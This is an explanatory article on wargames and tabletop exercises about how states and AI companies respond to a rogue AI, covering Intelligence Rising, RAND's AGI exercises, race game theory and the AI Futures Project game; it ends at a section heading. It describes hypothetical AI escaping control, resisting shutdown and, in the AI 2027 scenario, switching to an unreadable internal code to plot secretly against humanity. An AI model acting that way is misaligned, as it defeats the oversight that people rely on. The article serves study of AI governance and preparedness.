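# Wargames and tabletop exercises on how rival states and AI companies respond to a rogue AI

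## What a rogue-AI exercise is and how one is run

In a rogue-AI exercise, people play presidents, ministers, company heads and sometimes the AI itself, and decide what to do about an AI system that nobody controls. Researchers began running such exercises in about 2017, and think tanks and governments have since run their own. A session usually lasts between two hours and a day. The organisers describe a crisis, the players choose a response, and the organisers tell them how the situation has changed. There is almost no direct evidence of how rival states and AI companies would behave in such a crisis, so people look to these sessions for hints about who would cooperate, who would break an agreement and how long everyone would delay before acting.

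### Rogue AI and loss of control

A rogue AI is an AI system that acts against the wishes of those responsible for it and outside their control. An AI attacking a neighbouring country's power grid is rogue if its developers do not know why it is attacking and cannot stop it, but not if a government is using it to carry out the attack. The two attacks may look identical to the neighbour. Many of the scenarios therefore involve attribution, which means working out who or what caused an attack.

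"Loss of control" is a broader term than "rogue AI". *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), which more than 100 experts helped to prepare, uses it for situations where one or more general-purpose AI systems operate outside anyone's control and regaining control is extremely costly or impossible. The report distinguishes active loss of control, in which the AI itself undermines human oversight, from passive loss of control, in which people hand over so many decisions to AI that they can no longer supervise those decisions. Rogue-AI exercises deal with the active form. According to the report, an AI would need the ability to undermine control, a tendency to use that ability, and a deployment that gave it the opportunity, such as access to cloud computing or permission to run code.

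Exercises about how governments respond usually assume that regaining control is "extremely costly" rather than "impossible", so cutting networks or shutting down data centres might still work. Gruetzemacher (2026) points out in *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* that if regaining control is impossible, there is no response left to plan. He also distinguishes accidental loss of control, which stops once people break the links between the systems involved, from the adversarial kind, in which the AI adapts to whatever people do against it. Rogue AI is adversarial in this sense, which makes it awkward to represent with a script fixed in advance.

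Definitions of loss of control differ. *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* (Somani, Friedman and colleagues, 2025) defines it as any situation in which human oversight fails to adequately constrain an autonomous, general-purpose AI, with unintended and potentially catastrophic consequences. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) requires that there be "no clear path to regaining control". A dangerous incident that one company contains within a day could meet the first definition but not the second, so two exercises described as being about loss of control may give players quite different crises.

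Nobody has yet observed a full loss of control, and the real incidents of 2026, described in a later section, fell short of one. Experts disagree about how likely it is. In February 2026 Bengio and colleagues judged that the systems of that date lacked the combination of abilities it would take, though those abilities were improving. In *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI*, Uuk, Koivula and colleagues (2026) graded 19 studies of properties such as strategic deception and autonomous replication, and rated the overall evidence "weakly plausible". That rating describes the quality and direction of the evidence and is not a probability. It also covers only systems available up to mid-2025, which the review describes as a generation behind the frontier. They mainly criticized the studies for using artificial settings, and they doubt that researchers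 could responsibly test the most dangerous abilities in realistic ones. The scenarios in the exercises may be good, but they are therefore suppositions and not based on past cases.

### Why use a game

The lack of a record to study is one reason to run these games. RAND, an American research organisation that advises governments, has built a series of exercises around artificial general intelligence (AGI), a contested term that often means AI able to match people at every intellectual task. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes a scenario in which US officials face an attack by uncontrolled AI agents. It argues that the effects of AGI are too uncertain for governments to legislate for most of them in advance, so policy will more likely develop through particular crises. A game helps when researchers do not yet know which factors matter or how they connect,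 because they can learn this from how experienced players argue about it.

The other reason is that the outcome depends on how several parties react to one another. A government that shuts down its own data centres gains little if its rival leaves the same AI running. The rival's willingness to follow depends on whether it believes the shutdown is real, and a company that expects both governments to hesitate may hesitate too. An analyst working alone has to write every side's moves and will tend to choose ones that make sense to the analyst. Separate players each have their own information and can surprise one another. In many of the exercises, however, nobody plays the rival, so they lack this advantage.

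Neither reason makes a game a forecast. Researchers at the Hoover Institution, which is building an open archive of wargames, value games for insight into why and how an outcome came about. A later section covers the research on how well role-play has predicted real decisions.

### Decision games, tabletop exercises and wargames

"Exercise" is the general word for all of these formats. In a wargame, people make decisions for opposing sides, and those decisions affect what they face next. A tabletop exercise is shorter, usually no more than a few hours, and the players discuss how to respond to a prepared scenario.

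Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues (2025), in *Strategic insights from simulation gaming of AI race dynamics*, sort the formats by the resources they need and the detail they yield. A decision game takes one or two hours. The facilitator, who leads the session, gives the players a prompt and asks what they would do and why. Their answers usually don't affect the scenario, so nobody has to work out the consequences. The game works nearly as well by video call. A tabletop exercise takes longer to prepare and play, but one facilitator can often run it. Full-scale wargames can last more than a week. They take months or even more than a year to plan and need a large staff of facilitators and note-takers, but they model complicated interactions in the most detail.

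In practice the categories overlap. RAND's AGI exercises last two hours, the length of a decision game, but RAND calls them tabletop exercises. Intelligence Rising, a role-playing game about a race between states and companies to build advanced AI, took about four and a half hours on average. Its creators also call it a tabletop exercise, although it has opposing sides whose choices change what follows, the defining feature of a wargame. *AI National Security Scenarios*, from the Canadian think tank CIGI, draws on a full-day exercise that CIGI held with Canada's Privy Council Office in spring 2025.

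All of these are among the shorter exercises. RAND chose a short format so that officials would need no preparation and the team could repeat a scenario with many groups, but a short exercise covers less detail. In two hours a group can agree that the government should isolate infected data centres, though it is unlikely to discover that nobody in the room knows whom to call.

### One run from start to finish

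A run is one group of players playing an exercise once. In a hypothetical run that follows the usual sequence, four teams of two or three people play the US government, the Chinese government, an American AI company and a Chinese one.

Each team starts with a description of its role that sets out its goals, its powers and what it will refuse to do. Exercises differ in how far players should act the part. Smith and colleagues wanted only light role-play, in which players represented the interests of their office without imitating anyone who had held it.

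An expert then tells the players in a briefing that power stations have failed in three countries and that copies of the American company's newest model have turned up on servers the company does not own. The players can question the expert. RAND sets its scenarios 12 to 18 months ahead and tells players to assume that the rest of the world has hardly changed, so they don't need a long explanation of the future.

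The teams now choose their actions for the first turn, which represents a fixed period, perhaps a week. Actions can be public or private. The US team announces that it will close the affected data centres and offers China its technical findings, while the American company tells only the facilitator that it will keep one copy of the model running to finish a product. In Intelligence Rising, the teams commit to their actions without knowing what the others have chosen that turn. Private actions allow secret defection, in which one party breaks an agreement while the others keep to it. This cannot happen in an exercise where all the players sit on one team and talk openly.

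The facilitator then decides what the actions achieved and briefs the teams on the new situation, which opens the second turn. The data centres are now offline, the attacks continue, and Chinese engineers have found traffic from the copy that the American company kept. After the last turn, the players step out of their roles and discuss what they did. RAND's facilitators ask players to judge their first responses with hindsight. In some runs, they also ask players to "backcast", which means working out what someone could have done before the crisis to prevent or soften it.

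Finally, the organisers write an after-action report on what the players discussed and decided. RAND's analysts compare notes from several runs and identify the issues that decisions depended on, the capabilities players wished they had, and the plans players thought someone should have written. They also include points that players only implied, so the report is an interpretation. Readers often cannot tell from it how many players held a particular view.

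### Who decides what happens

Adjudication means deciding the outcome of the players' actions. In the invented case, someone has to decide whether closing the data centres weakened the AI.

Designers can settle this in advance with fixed rules or dice. For example, a joint US-Chinese shutdown might succeed on a roll of four or more, and a shutdown by one country alone only on a six. Every group then faces the same odds, which makes runs easier to compare, but the designers have to guess those odds. Some organisers also write the next turn before the session starts. RAND uses a two-turn scenario of this kind, so the second turn shows how players react to worse news, but not what their first decisions would have caused.

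A facilitator can instead decide on the spot. This is quick and lets players try anything, including moves no designer foresaw, but it makes the result depend on one person's beliefs about AI. Gruetzemacher and colleagues acknowledge that their facilitators varied in how they decided whether an advanced AI system was safe, which may be the most important ruling in a rogue-AI game.

Matrix games fall between the two. Players can still propose any action, but the adjudicator uses a table to score it against the resources their side holds or has committed to it. This makes the reasons for each decision easier to see and dispute.

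Larger games often give the task to a white cell, a group of people who take part only as adjudicators. Gruetzemacher and colleagues describe white cells as a way to add objectivity and prevent suspicion of the facilitator. Goldblum and Reddie (2023), in *Integrating the Art and Science of Wargaming*, see them as a source of bias, since people outside the game are steering it and, in the worst case, could steer it towards the result a sponsor wants. A white cell dilutes the views of any one person, but its members cannot look up how a rogue AI responds to a shutdown the way adjudicators of a tank battle can look up the range of the guns.

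### Games that teach and games that produce findings

Elizabeth Bartels, a RAND researcher who specialises in gaming, divides the games that inform policy into four kinds, which Gruetzemacher and colleagues summarise. The examples here are invented.

- **Exploring a system:** experts reveal how they think a problem works and how it might develop, for instance which systems they expect a rogue AI to attack next.
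- **Comparing conditions:** organisers change a circumstance between runs, such as whether Washington and Beijing have an emergency hotline, and see whether decisions change with it.
- **Finding new options:** players look for responses that break with existing policy.
- **Evaluating choices:** organisers judge the players' decisions against a standard, such as a government's existing emergency plan.

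All four exist to collect information, whereas a teaching game exists to change what the players know, which can lead to a different design. A designer who wants ministers to feel the danger of a rogue AI may reasonably build a game in which the danger nearly always arrives. It would then be a mistake to count the disasters and report them as a result. Intelligence Rising is mainly a teaching game, according to its creators, though they also draw lessons about strategy from it. Bartels warns that in open classroom role-play, players bring in their own beliefs, the instructor cannot check them all, and the game can leave players firmly believing something false.

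Goldblum and Reddie also distinguish exploration from analysis, and complain that people often confuse the two. Exploration brings informed people together to find out what they would need to know or have. Analysis answers a specific question, and they want it done as an experiment, with at least two versions of a game that differ in one condition, players assigned to them at random, and many repetitions. They took this approach with SIGNAL, a nuclear game whose designers could control which weapons each player held. The results gave some support to the theory that low-yield nuclear weapons make nuclear use more likely. Most traditional wargames take place only once, so each illustrates one possible future.

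On this scale, RAND's AGI exercises are exploratory. They can show what experienced officials ask for, argue about and overlook, but they aren't enough to support a claim such as "most governments would cooperate."

### From nuclear crises to AI

By the 1960s researchers were gaming nuclear catastrophes, and Herman Kahn at RAND was pioneering the use of written scenarios for planning. The most direct predecessor of RAND's AI exercises came just after the Cold War. *"The Day After..." Study* (Millot, Molander and Wilson, 1993) examined how the US government might respond as nuclear weapons spread to new owners. Its 239 participants each played one or more of four scenarios, the first of which concerned the loss of central control over the Soviet arsenal.

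Groups of six to twelve people acted as advisers to the US president and wrote a decision memo at each of three steps. The first step was set on the day of a critical change in the nuclear situation, and the second on the day after someone had used a nuclear weapon. In the third, the groups went back to "the day before", months or years earlier, and considered which policies might have prevented the crisis or limited the damage.

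Millot and colleagues considered having a second group play the new nuclear power, but decided against it because two-sided games might vary too much to compare, and managing them would distract the team from watching the players. RAND's AI exercises, which were inspired by this method, also have players on only one side. In the Robot Insurgency scenario, all the players advised the US president, and they discussed China but nobody played it. The exercise therefore gives useful evidence about what American officials would want to do, but not about how Beijing would respond.

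A second line of exercises began in July 2017, when Owen Cotton-Barratt and Michael Page at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute and Shahar Avin at Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk tried out an unstructured role-play about AI strategy. It grew into Intelligence Rising, in which separate teams play rival states and companies and the facilitator decides how the AI behaves. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, has a player act as the AI instead.

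RAND has also used its format for related problems. The Two Moonshots scenario is about rival AI programmes (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025, *Infinite Potential*). In the Viral Uplift scenario, the accidental release of an AI-generated virus leads to a pandemic (Shenk, Chessen and colleagues, 2026, *Infinite Potential*).

| Exercise and account | Organiser | Dates | Runs | Who played | Players for rivals? | Player for the AI? |
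|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intelligence Rising, Gruetzemacher and colleagues | Researchers at Cambridge, Oxford and elsewhere | September 2020 to July 2024 | 43 | Students, academics, think tanks, AI and insurance companies; usually 8–12 people | Yes, states and companies | No |
| Robot Insurgency, Smith and colleagues | RAND | Two months from spring 2025 | 4 | Current and former US officials, RAND and other analysts | No | No |
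| Two Moonshots, Predd and colleagues | RAND | Report of October 2025 | Several | People advising a fictional US president | No | No |
| Viral Uplift, Shenk and colleagues | RAND | Report of April 2026 | 10 | 119 senior officials, analysts and subject experts | No | No |

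## Games of an AI race between states and companies

The 43 games of Intelligence Rising total almost 200 hours of play. In each game, teams compete over about ten simulated years to build an extremely powerful AI system. Nearly all of the play takes place before any AI has escaped control, and if a team releases an unsafe system, the facilitator narrates the disaster and the game ends. The games therefore provide evidence about the race that might produce a rogue AI, and about how much the United States, China and the companies would trust one another when it appeared, but little about how they would respond to it.

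### The rules

A standard game has four teams: the US government, the Chinese government, an American technology company (Alphabet or Microsoft) and a Chinese one (Tencent or Baidu). *Exploring AI Futures Through Role Play* (Avin, Gruetzemacher and Fox, 2019) describes an early version in which each player also had a particular post, such as US secretary of defense or head of Tencent's AI lab.

A game has four to six turns, each of which represents two years and takes about half an hour. The teams negotiate and then each commit to two policy actions. According to *A Strategic Exploration of AI Futures*, the slides that introduce new players to the rules, at least one of the two has to be public. An action can be anything the players think of, from a treaty to an invasion. To carry it out, teams draw on four resources: soft power (persuasion, legislation and attracting talent), hard power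 (military force), cyber power (hacking and defending against hackers) and a budget. The facilitator rolls several dice, and each five or six counts as a success.

Each team also assigns its AI researchers to projects on a "technology tree", a chart showing which discoveries must come before others. Radically transformative AI, meaning AI that would change society as much as farming or the steam engine did, is at the top. It can be either AGI, which in the game means a single AI agent pursuing goals, or "comprehensive AI services", a collection of more specialised systems that together can do as much.

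Discoveries along the way strengthen a team, but many also create "concerns", such as disinformation. Unaddressed concerns and hostile actions between the United States and China lower a global stability score, which starts at 7 out of 10. A US presidential election takes place every second turn. The facilitator decides it with a dice roll, taking into account the economy, civil unrest and foreign interference.

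A team wins if it safely develops transformative AI or keeps one of its four resources three points above the next-highest team's for a full turn. Everyone loses if stability falls to zero or anyone develops transformative AI without sufficient safety measures. The slides don't list a shared victory.

This scoring affects how to interpret most of the results. Under the rules, a team loses no more if the world ends than if its rival wins. Facilitators ask players to act as real leaders might, and many players surely care what happens to the world in the game, but those who only want to win have a reason to gamble if they expect their rival to beat them.

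### Who joined forces

Players nearly always formed national blocs. The Chinese government and its technology company often behaved as a single actor. Although the facilitator had introduced them as separate teams, their players would choose to spend most of a game planning together at the same table. US government players spent the early turns trying to win over the American companies, which usually sided with them but wanted something in return, such as light regulation. Gruetzemacher and colleagues also saw American companies hide their actions from their government much more often than Chinese companies did.

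Joint organisations, such as an American industry group on AI safety or a partnership between a government and a company, tended to appear in the middle of a game. Towards the end, the Chinese government often nationalised its company. The American government usually formed a partnership instead, in which the company kept the final say over deployment and the state was ready to defend it by force. The facilitators concluded that cooperation is hard and usually comes from the top down, when a government takes a company over or goes into business with it.

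China coordinated more easily partly because the designers assumed it would. Under the rules, if the American team tries to nationalise a company, the facilitator makes the team pass extra checks that represent opposition in Congress or a legal challenge from the company. The players came up with the shared table themselves, but they were mostly Europeans and Americans acting on what they believed about China. Officials in Beijing and managers at Tencent might have disagreed more.

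Cooperation between the American and Chinese blocs was much rarer. Avin and colleagues did find that players reached agreements more easily when they started cooperating early or recognised a common threat, such as a dangerous technology close to completion or a major accident. Players would then sometimes excuse earlier spying and sabotage. This is the game's closest evidence on how rivals would respond to a rogue AI. It is encouraging but preliminary, because it comes from a small number of games with an early set of rules. A rogue AI would also be harder to agree on than an unfinished technology, whose developers are known and can stop, because rivals would first have to believe that neither of them had sent it.

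In almost every game at least one team advocated for AI safety, sometimes starting only halfway through. Gruetzemacher and colleagues suggest that this might reflect the players' own convictions or a cynical attempt to gain soft power. Companies spent a lot of time persuading governments, including the rival government, that safety was important. They often did little safety research themselves until the end, or tried to get governments to pay for it.

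### Broken agreements

Only a few games produced an agreement to slow AI development down or to pursue it jointly, and usually at least one party with substantial research capacity defected. Facilitators can test whether a treaty holds with an optional rule called the defection check. Each party secretly tells the facilitator whether it is complying or trying to defect, and the facilitator indicates how easy it would be to defect undetected, based on how much effort the parties put into verification.

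Even if treaties usually had at least one defector, most parties may have been acting in good faith. If each of a treaty's four parties independently has an 80% chance of complying, the chance that all four comply is 0.8⁴, or about 41%, so at least one would defect from about 59% of such treaties. The published results don't include the share of individual parties that defected, so they don't show whether defection was common among parties or whether treaties usually failed because of a single defector.

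The check may also encourage the behaviour it measures, because the facilitator privately offers every party the option to cheat. A real company would have to think of cheating itself, then hide the computers and keep its staff quiet. But players also deceived one another without being prompted. In most games, teams secretly used underhand methods that they condemned in public. Gruetzemacher and colleagues give the example of Microsoft signing a treaty against advancing AI capabilities until the necessary safety research is complete, then carrying on in secret. Players could have demanded strict audits of the companies, but rarely made this a priority.

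Agreements sought late in the game did worst. Rivals who had raced for most of the game often opened talks near the end, and under time pressure they usually failed to find terms that suited both states. When they did reach an agreement, defections often led to cyberattacks or military conflict in the final minutes. The facilitators think the most promising approach is to build trust over years and then sign treaties with rigorous verification.

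Elections also disrupted agreements. When the presidency passed from a Democrat to a Republican, the US team often abandoned its previous strategy on the next turn, and other states could no longer rely on its commitments. The size of the effect depended on how players portrayed the new president, and the facilitators noticed that even American players struggled to switch quickly from playing a president of one party to playing one of the other. The partisan pattern may therefore reflect only what these players expected of each party. A safer conclusion is that a treaty that depends on one administration's goodwill can fail when that administration leaves.

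### The same race in game theory

Economists and political scientists often describe such races as a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by defecting whatever the other does, although both would be better off if they cooperated. *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026), a paper for RAND, applies this to the United States and China. If they play the game once, mutual cooperation would bring the most economic growth, but they end up sabotaging each other. Root then adds "wonder weapons" that might come with AGI, repeated rounds and the option of a pre-emptive strike, and each addition makes the rivalry less stable. The last version adds accumulating risks that threaten both countries, such as misuse of AI or AI that pursues unintended goals. These risks could give them a reason to cooperate.

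Another RAND model makes it easier to see where the switch from rivalry to cooperation comes. Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025), in *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, let each country choose between a careful pace and an accelerated one. The country that develops AGI first receives a payoff A and the other receives a smaller payoff B. If only one country accelerates, the careful one still has a probability x, less than a half, of getting there first. If either accelerates, both pay a shared cost c, which stands for the added risk of catastrophe. Accelerating against a careful rival pays when

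(0.5 − x)(A − B) > c.

The left side is a country's expected gain from its better chance of coming first. In an invented example where A is 100, B is 20 and x is 0.3, the gain from accelerating is 0.2 × 80, or 16. The table shows the payoffs when the shared cost is smaller than this gain and when it is larger.

| What the countries do | Payoffs if c = 10 | Payoffs if c = 30 |
|---|---|---|
| Both are careful | 60 each | 60 each |
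| One accelerates alone | 66 for that country, 34 for its rival | 46 for that country, 14 for its rival |
| Both accelerate | 50 each | 30 each |

With a cost of 10, a country gains by accelerating whether its rival is careful (66 instead of 60) or not (50 instead of 34), so the game is a prisoner's dilemma. With a cost of 30, a country should do whatever it expects its rival to do. If the rival is careful, accelerating would reduce the country's payoff from 60 to 46. If the rival accelerates, accelerating too would raise it from 14 to 30. Greater danger therefore makes cooperation possible but not certain. Each country still needs good evidence of what the other is doing, which is why Abraham and colleagues put so much weight on verification.

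In Intelligence Rising, the winner takes the prize and everyone else loses, so the gap between A and B is about as wide as it can be. The cost c matters little to a team that expects to lose anyway. The theory therefore predicts frequent defection, and the players did defect. In Abraham and colleagues' model of a race over many rounds, countries find it easier to stay careful while AGI is unlikely to arrive in the current round and careful development brings better returns in the meantime. Those returns matter less as AGI gets closer, which fits the timing in the games, where agreements broke down near the end.

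The match between the models and the games only modestly supports either, since the designers of all of them assumed a large prize for coming first. Both RAND models also treat a country as a single decision-maker, whereas one of the most frequent deceptions in the games was by American companies against their own government. Such deception could cause a treaty to fail even if Washington fully intended to keep it.

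A rogue AI that had already escaped would change the payoffs again. In the model, two careful countries avoid the cost c. Once an AI is attacking both, holding back no longer protects either, and each must decide whether to join a costly shutdown.

### Attacks by the runner-up

In quite a few games, the bloc that was behind attacked the leader to stop it from completing transformative AI. Typically, a government and its company learned from espionage or published research that a rival was close, then launched a joint cyber operation to halt or steal the project. Late in the game, one bloc often led in AI research while the other led in cyber power, which made theft attractive. The leading companies sometimes pooled their cyber defences with their government's, but they could still lose the dice roll. If a theft succeeded on the last turn, two blocs could deploy transformative AI instead of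 one.

Some attacks were military, and in a few games players used nuclear weapons. Military conflict never improved the outcome. It destroyed data centres and safety research, deprived the teams of AI talent, and gave the remaining players a strong reason to rush deployment. The facilitators noticed that building up hard power could be less destabilising than building up cyber power, perhaps because armies are harder to expand in secret than hacking units.

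When two American companies raced each other and neglected safety, the Chinese team sometimes attacked because it considered the race too dangerous, or a threat to its national security. Gruetzemacher and colleagues think that a state in second place will tend to feel justified in attacking, because it might lose its independence if a rival develops transformative AI. They came to believe that a good outcome often requires an agreement guaranteeing that both political systems survive. Although strongly committed to Western values, they became more willing over the years to accept a Chinese victory, especially under such an agreement.

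Players who have spent several turns hacking one another have good reason to blame a rival for the next cyberattack, even when an escaped AI is responsible. They could also mistake a sincere attempt at containment for sabotage, since breaking into another country's data centre to shut down a rogue AI looks much like breaking in to cripple that country's research.

How often conflict breaks out also depends on the moderator. TIME's *Beyond human control* (2025) describes a game in Paris with 12 former officials, academics and AI researchers. About an hour in, the US team blocked all chip exports to China, and the moderator announced that this had raised the odds of a Chinese invasion of Taiwan, where the most advanced chip factories are. Players had to plan around the moderator's view of cause and effect, though many analysts would agree with it.

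Gruetzemacher and colleagues report that in about a third of the most recent of the 43 games, competition for computing power was the main reason for China's actions towards Taiwan and led China to invade the island and seize its chip factories. That proportion reflects both what players chose and what facilitators told them to expect. Losing the factories slowed AI development but did not stop it.

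### Governments that acted late

Government players usually responded to problems after they appeared. Some were still working on misinformation and data governance while companies were automating jobs on a large scale or closing in on transformative AI. Many struggled to devise regulations that would have made much difference. Governments that took strong early action on safety sometimes shifted their attention to other goals in later turns. The United States was often preoccupied with elections and could use up its actions trying to win the next one. By the fourth turn, stability had typically dropped from 7 to 2 or 3.

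The designers built much of this into the rules, under which companies would race ahead and create problems unless governments regulated or planned for them early. They also set the pace of technical progress faster than their own median forecasts, so that players would experience rapid change while the politics stayed familiar. To their chagrin, they later found that the accelerated pace was closer to reality than their forecasts. Finally, two policy actions per turn amount to about one a year, whereas a real government can regulate chatbots, negotiate with China and fight an election in the same month.

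Players chose how to spend the actions the rules gave them, but the games cannot show how long a government would take to respond to a rogue AI. The shortest unit of time in the games is two years, while decisions in such a crisis might have to be made within hours.

### Deployment and the safety roll

When a team had transformative AI ready to release, the facilitator in almost all games explicitly offered the team the choice of waiting. According to Gruetzemacher and colleagues, no team ever postponed deployment because of imminent safety concerns. Many of the players knew the arguments about AI risk well and had repeated them during the game.

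Players did sometimes pause development earlier, before AGI. The facilitators list this among the actions that frequently led to better endings, though they consider it "perhaps less realistic". It seems that players could agree to stop before AGI but would not stop once they had reached it. A later section compares these pauses with real companies' pauses in training.

Each team that deploys rolls dice separately to find out whether its system is safe, and one unsafe system is enough to cause a disaster. As a made-up example, suppose each system is safe with probability 0.8. The chance of a safe outcome is 0.8 if one team deploys, 0.64 (0.8 × 0.8) if two do, and 0.512 if three do. The risk of disaster therefore rises from 20% with one team to almost 49% with three, even though no system is less safe. To keep the risk at 20% with three teams, each system would have to be about 93% safe.

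About 49 in a hundred such games would end in catastrophe. The players would contribute to that result only through the decision of three teams to deploy. The rules give each system a 0.8 chance of being safe, roll for each one separately and treat a single failure as a catastrophe. A report that a race between three developers has a nearly even chance of catastrophe would therefore depend on those rules. A different designer could reasonably assume that all three companies use the same safety methods, so that their systems succeed or fail together. The chance that all are safe would then be 0.8, however many teams deployed. Another designer might let safe AI systems help contain an unsafe one, and the game could then continue past the point where Intelligence Rising stops.

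In the games run by Gruetzemacher and colleagues, more than one team often reached transformative AI on the final turn, so the multiplication matters in practice. They also usually required a safety roll even when every party had kept to an agreement to go slowly, to represent how hard the technical problem is. The number of bad endings is therefore not independent evidence for their view that races are dangerous, though that view may well be right.

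The same arithmetic helps to explain why nobody waited. Suppose a team could raise the chance that its system is safe from 80% to 95% by holding it back for a turn. If the other two teams deploy anyway, the chance that all three systems are safe rises only from 0.512 to 0.608, and the cautious team gives its rivals a chance to win first. If all three wait, the chance is 0.857. Waiting therefore makes most sense as a joint decision, but by that stage the teams rarely trusted one another enough to make one. On the last turn, teams also had no later turn in which to deploy. A real company would still have to deal with customers, regulators and possibly a lawsuit after deploying, so the end of the session may have made players more reckless than their real counterparts would be.

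This result still deserves attention because the facilitators directly offered the players a cautious option and the players turned it down. It shows that people who understand a danger can still choose to run the risk when a rival is close behind, but not how often they would do so if the consequences were real.

### How the facilitators reached their findings

The study is a structured collection of the facilitators' impressions. Shahar Avin, James Fox and Ross Gruetzemacher helped to design Intelligence Rising, ran the 43 games between them and co-wrote the paper. They acknowledge that these roles allowed them to steer the stories, knowingly or not. They also shared lessons throughout the four years, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement among three independent observers would be.

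The team took some precautions, such as encouraging facilitators to complete a form after each game with an account of the main events and a ranking of eleven themes, including espionage and international agreements. Alexander Saeri, a co-author who had run none of the games, gave each facilitator their own past forms to refresh their memory. Each then listed recurring patterns independently before the three sorted the lists into groups together. But the forms cover only 17 of the 43 games, and only about a quarter of the games also had a report to the client. The rest depended heavily on memory, sometimes of games three or four years earlier, and people tend to remember dramatic outcomes such as nuclear war better than uneventful ones such as successful regulation.

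This is probably why the results are reported as "most games", "quite a few" and "a large minority", with few counts. They show that something happened repeatedly, but are not enough to estimate how likely it is. A later section considers what 43 games could show statistically even with complete records.

The players were unusual too. Five games took place at conferences of the effective altruism movement, whose members are often very concerned about AI risk. Most of the others were for existing groups that had heard of the game by word of mouth. In at least 39 games, some players worked in AI development or governance or were training to. Twenty-one games took place in Britain, seven in the United States and none in China.

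Players who worry about AI might be more willing than most people to propose safety agreements, so the games could overstate how often real leaders would try. That worry should also have made them more likely to postpone deployment, but they never did, so that result is harder to dismiss. The evidence is weakest on China. Players generally portrayed Beijing as more consistent than Washington and at least as serious about safety, but the facilitators doubt whether players' confidence in a role had anything to do with how accurately they played it.

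The game also left out organisations without advanced AI or direct power to regulate it, because the facilitators had found in early versions that these had little effect on the outcome. They admit that this missed the importance of young companies. Alphabet and Microsoft were in the game from the start, while OpenAI and other start-ups appeared only as outside events.

### Versions since 2023

In 2023 the team added a "policy tree", based on recent research into how governments could regulate the most advanced AI. The study excludes games that used it. The *Intelligence Rising* page from CSER, the Cambridge research centre where much of the work began, lists five versions of the game, including an educational board game and a free-form role-play for large groups. A charity called Technology Strategy Roleplay, founded in 2022, now oversees them.

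Newer games include more current companies. Axios' *Seeing the future of AI* (2025) describes a board game with teams for the Chinese and US governments and for companies such as OpenAI and China's DeepSeek. A shortened version takes about three hours, but Gruetzemacher told Axios that the team had spent a lot of time trying to shorten the game and "it just doesn't work".

The policy tree could help show whether governments were slow to act in the first 43 games because of the players' behaviour or because of the rules. If government players still acted too late when given a set of policies, a lack of ideas would be a less likely explanation. Earlier action would make the design of the first games a more likely cause. The team does not appear to have published results from games with the policy tree that would allow this comparison.

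## Games in which a player acts as the AI

In the AI Futures Project's tabletop exercise, one player acts as the AI and chooses what it does, so the game can continue after a team releases an unsafe system. Intelligence Rising ends at that point. The other players can rely on the AI, bargain with it, overlook what it is doing or try to shut it down. The exercise therefore gives some evidence on how governments and companies respond to a rogue AI, though nearly all of it comes from participants' accounts of single runs.

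### From a scenario to a game

The exercise uses the setting of AI 2027, a scenario that the nonprofit published in 2025. In it, AI systems become better than people at AI research, each generation helps build the next, and superhuman AI arrives by the end of 2027. The scenario has two endings. Scott Alexander, who rewrote the text to make it more engaging, explains the difference in Astral Codex Ten's *My Takeaways From AI 2027* (2025). In one ending, the AIs stop reasoning in English and use a faster internal code that researchers cannot read, which lets them secretly plot against humanity. In the other, the companies accept less capable systems that keep reasoning in English, simpler AIs monitor what the smarter ones tell each other, and humanity survives.

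According to the AI Futures Project's *About Us* page, the exercise begins in April 2027 in the scenario. An American company has just built an AI that programs better than any person. China has stolen its weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, and is running its own copy. The organisers chose this moment because it is the last they feel able to predict with any confidence. They think governments are unlikely to intervene in a major way before then, but will consider "extreme moves" afterwards.

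The exercise's late start makes agreement harder. Gruetzemacher and colleagues thought the most promising treaties in their own games depended on years of building trust, and players in this exercise have only months. The exercise can show what rivals try once they are already racing and stealing from each other, but not whether an earlier agreement would have held.

A run takes about four hours and suits 8 to 14 people. *AI 2027 Tabletop Exercise*, a version from the Montréal community for AI safety, ethics, and governance whose scenario starts in January 2028, has roles for the US government, a leading AI company's management and its safety team, China, the press and public, and the AIs. Each turn lasts about 30 minutes and represents one to three months. The facilitator, called "Reality" in this version, plays the rest of the world and settles contested actions, rolling dice when the outcome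 is uncertain. Other groups have changed the pace, and one planned ten-minute turns that each represent a month.

The AI's abilities, including its skill at training stronger AIs, rise on a schedule taken from the scenario. A dice roll decides whether its values are aligned (it wants what its developers intended), misaligned or some mixture. The organisers use dice because they believe nobody yet knows how to make AI systems reliably behave as people want. A run can therefore be used to explore what people do if AI progresses that fast or turns out misaligned, but not to test whether either will happen.

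### What the organisers have published

The AI Futures Project has run its game more than 30 times, with participants including researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, congressional staff and journalists. According to the organisers' one-paragraph summary of the results, most runs end with superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any person. Sometimes governments fail to act and the leading company ends up with the power. Cyberattacks happen in every run, China sometimes invades Taiwan, and a few runs have escalated to a third world war.

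Even without a count, "every time" suggests that no group of players, whatever their politics or profession, got through the race without hacking. The starting position helps explain this, since China has already stolen an AI when play begins. The frequent arrival of superintelligence is less informative than the hacking, because it happens on schedule unless players stop it.

The organisers do not appear to have published the full rules, a tally of outcomes or an after-action report. The AI Futures Project's blog posts from December 2025 to October 2026 include no such report. More than a dozen earlier runs, with hundreds of participants, informed the AI 2027 scenario, which now sets the pace and starting point of new runs. A run that unfolds much like the scenario is therefore weak confirmation of either the scenario or the exercise.

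The remaining evidence is participants' own accounts. The accounts below cover five runs, fewer than one in six of the total. People are more likely to write about a run with a striking ending, so the five are probably not typical. Some runs take place under the Chatham House Rule, which lets participants repeat what they heard but not reveal who said it or who attended. Because of the rule, one writer could not disclose even their own role. The rule helps officials speak freely, but it prevents readers from asking the other players whether they remember the same events.

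A single account of a game can still show that an outcome is possible under the rules and how it came about. This helps people writing emergency plans, who need to know how a shutdown might fail even if they don't know how often it would.

### A good ending that depended on the dice

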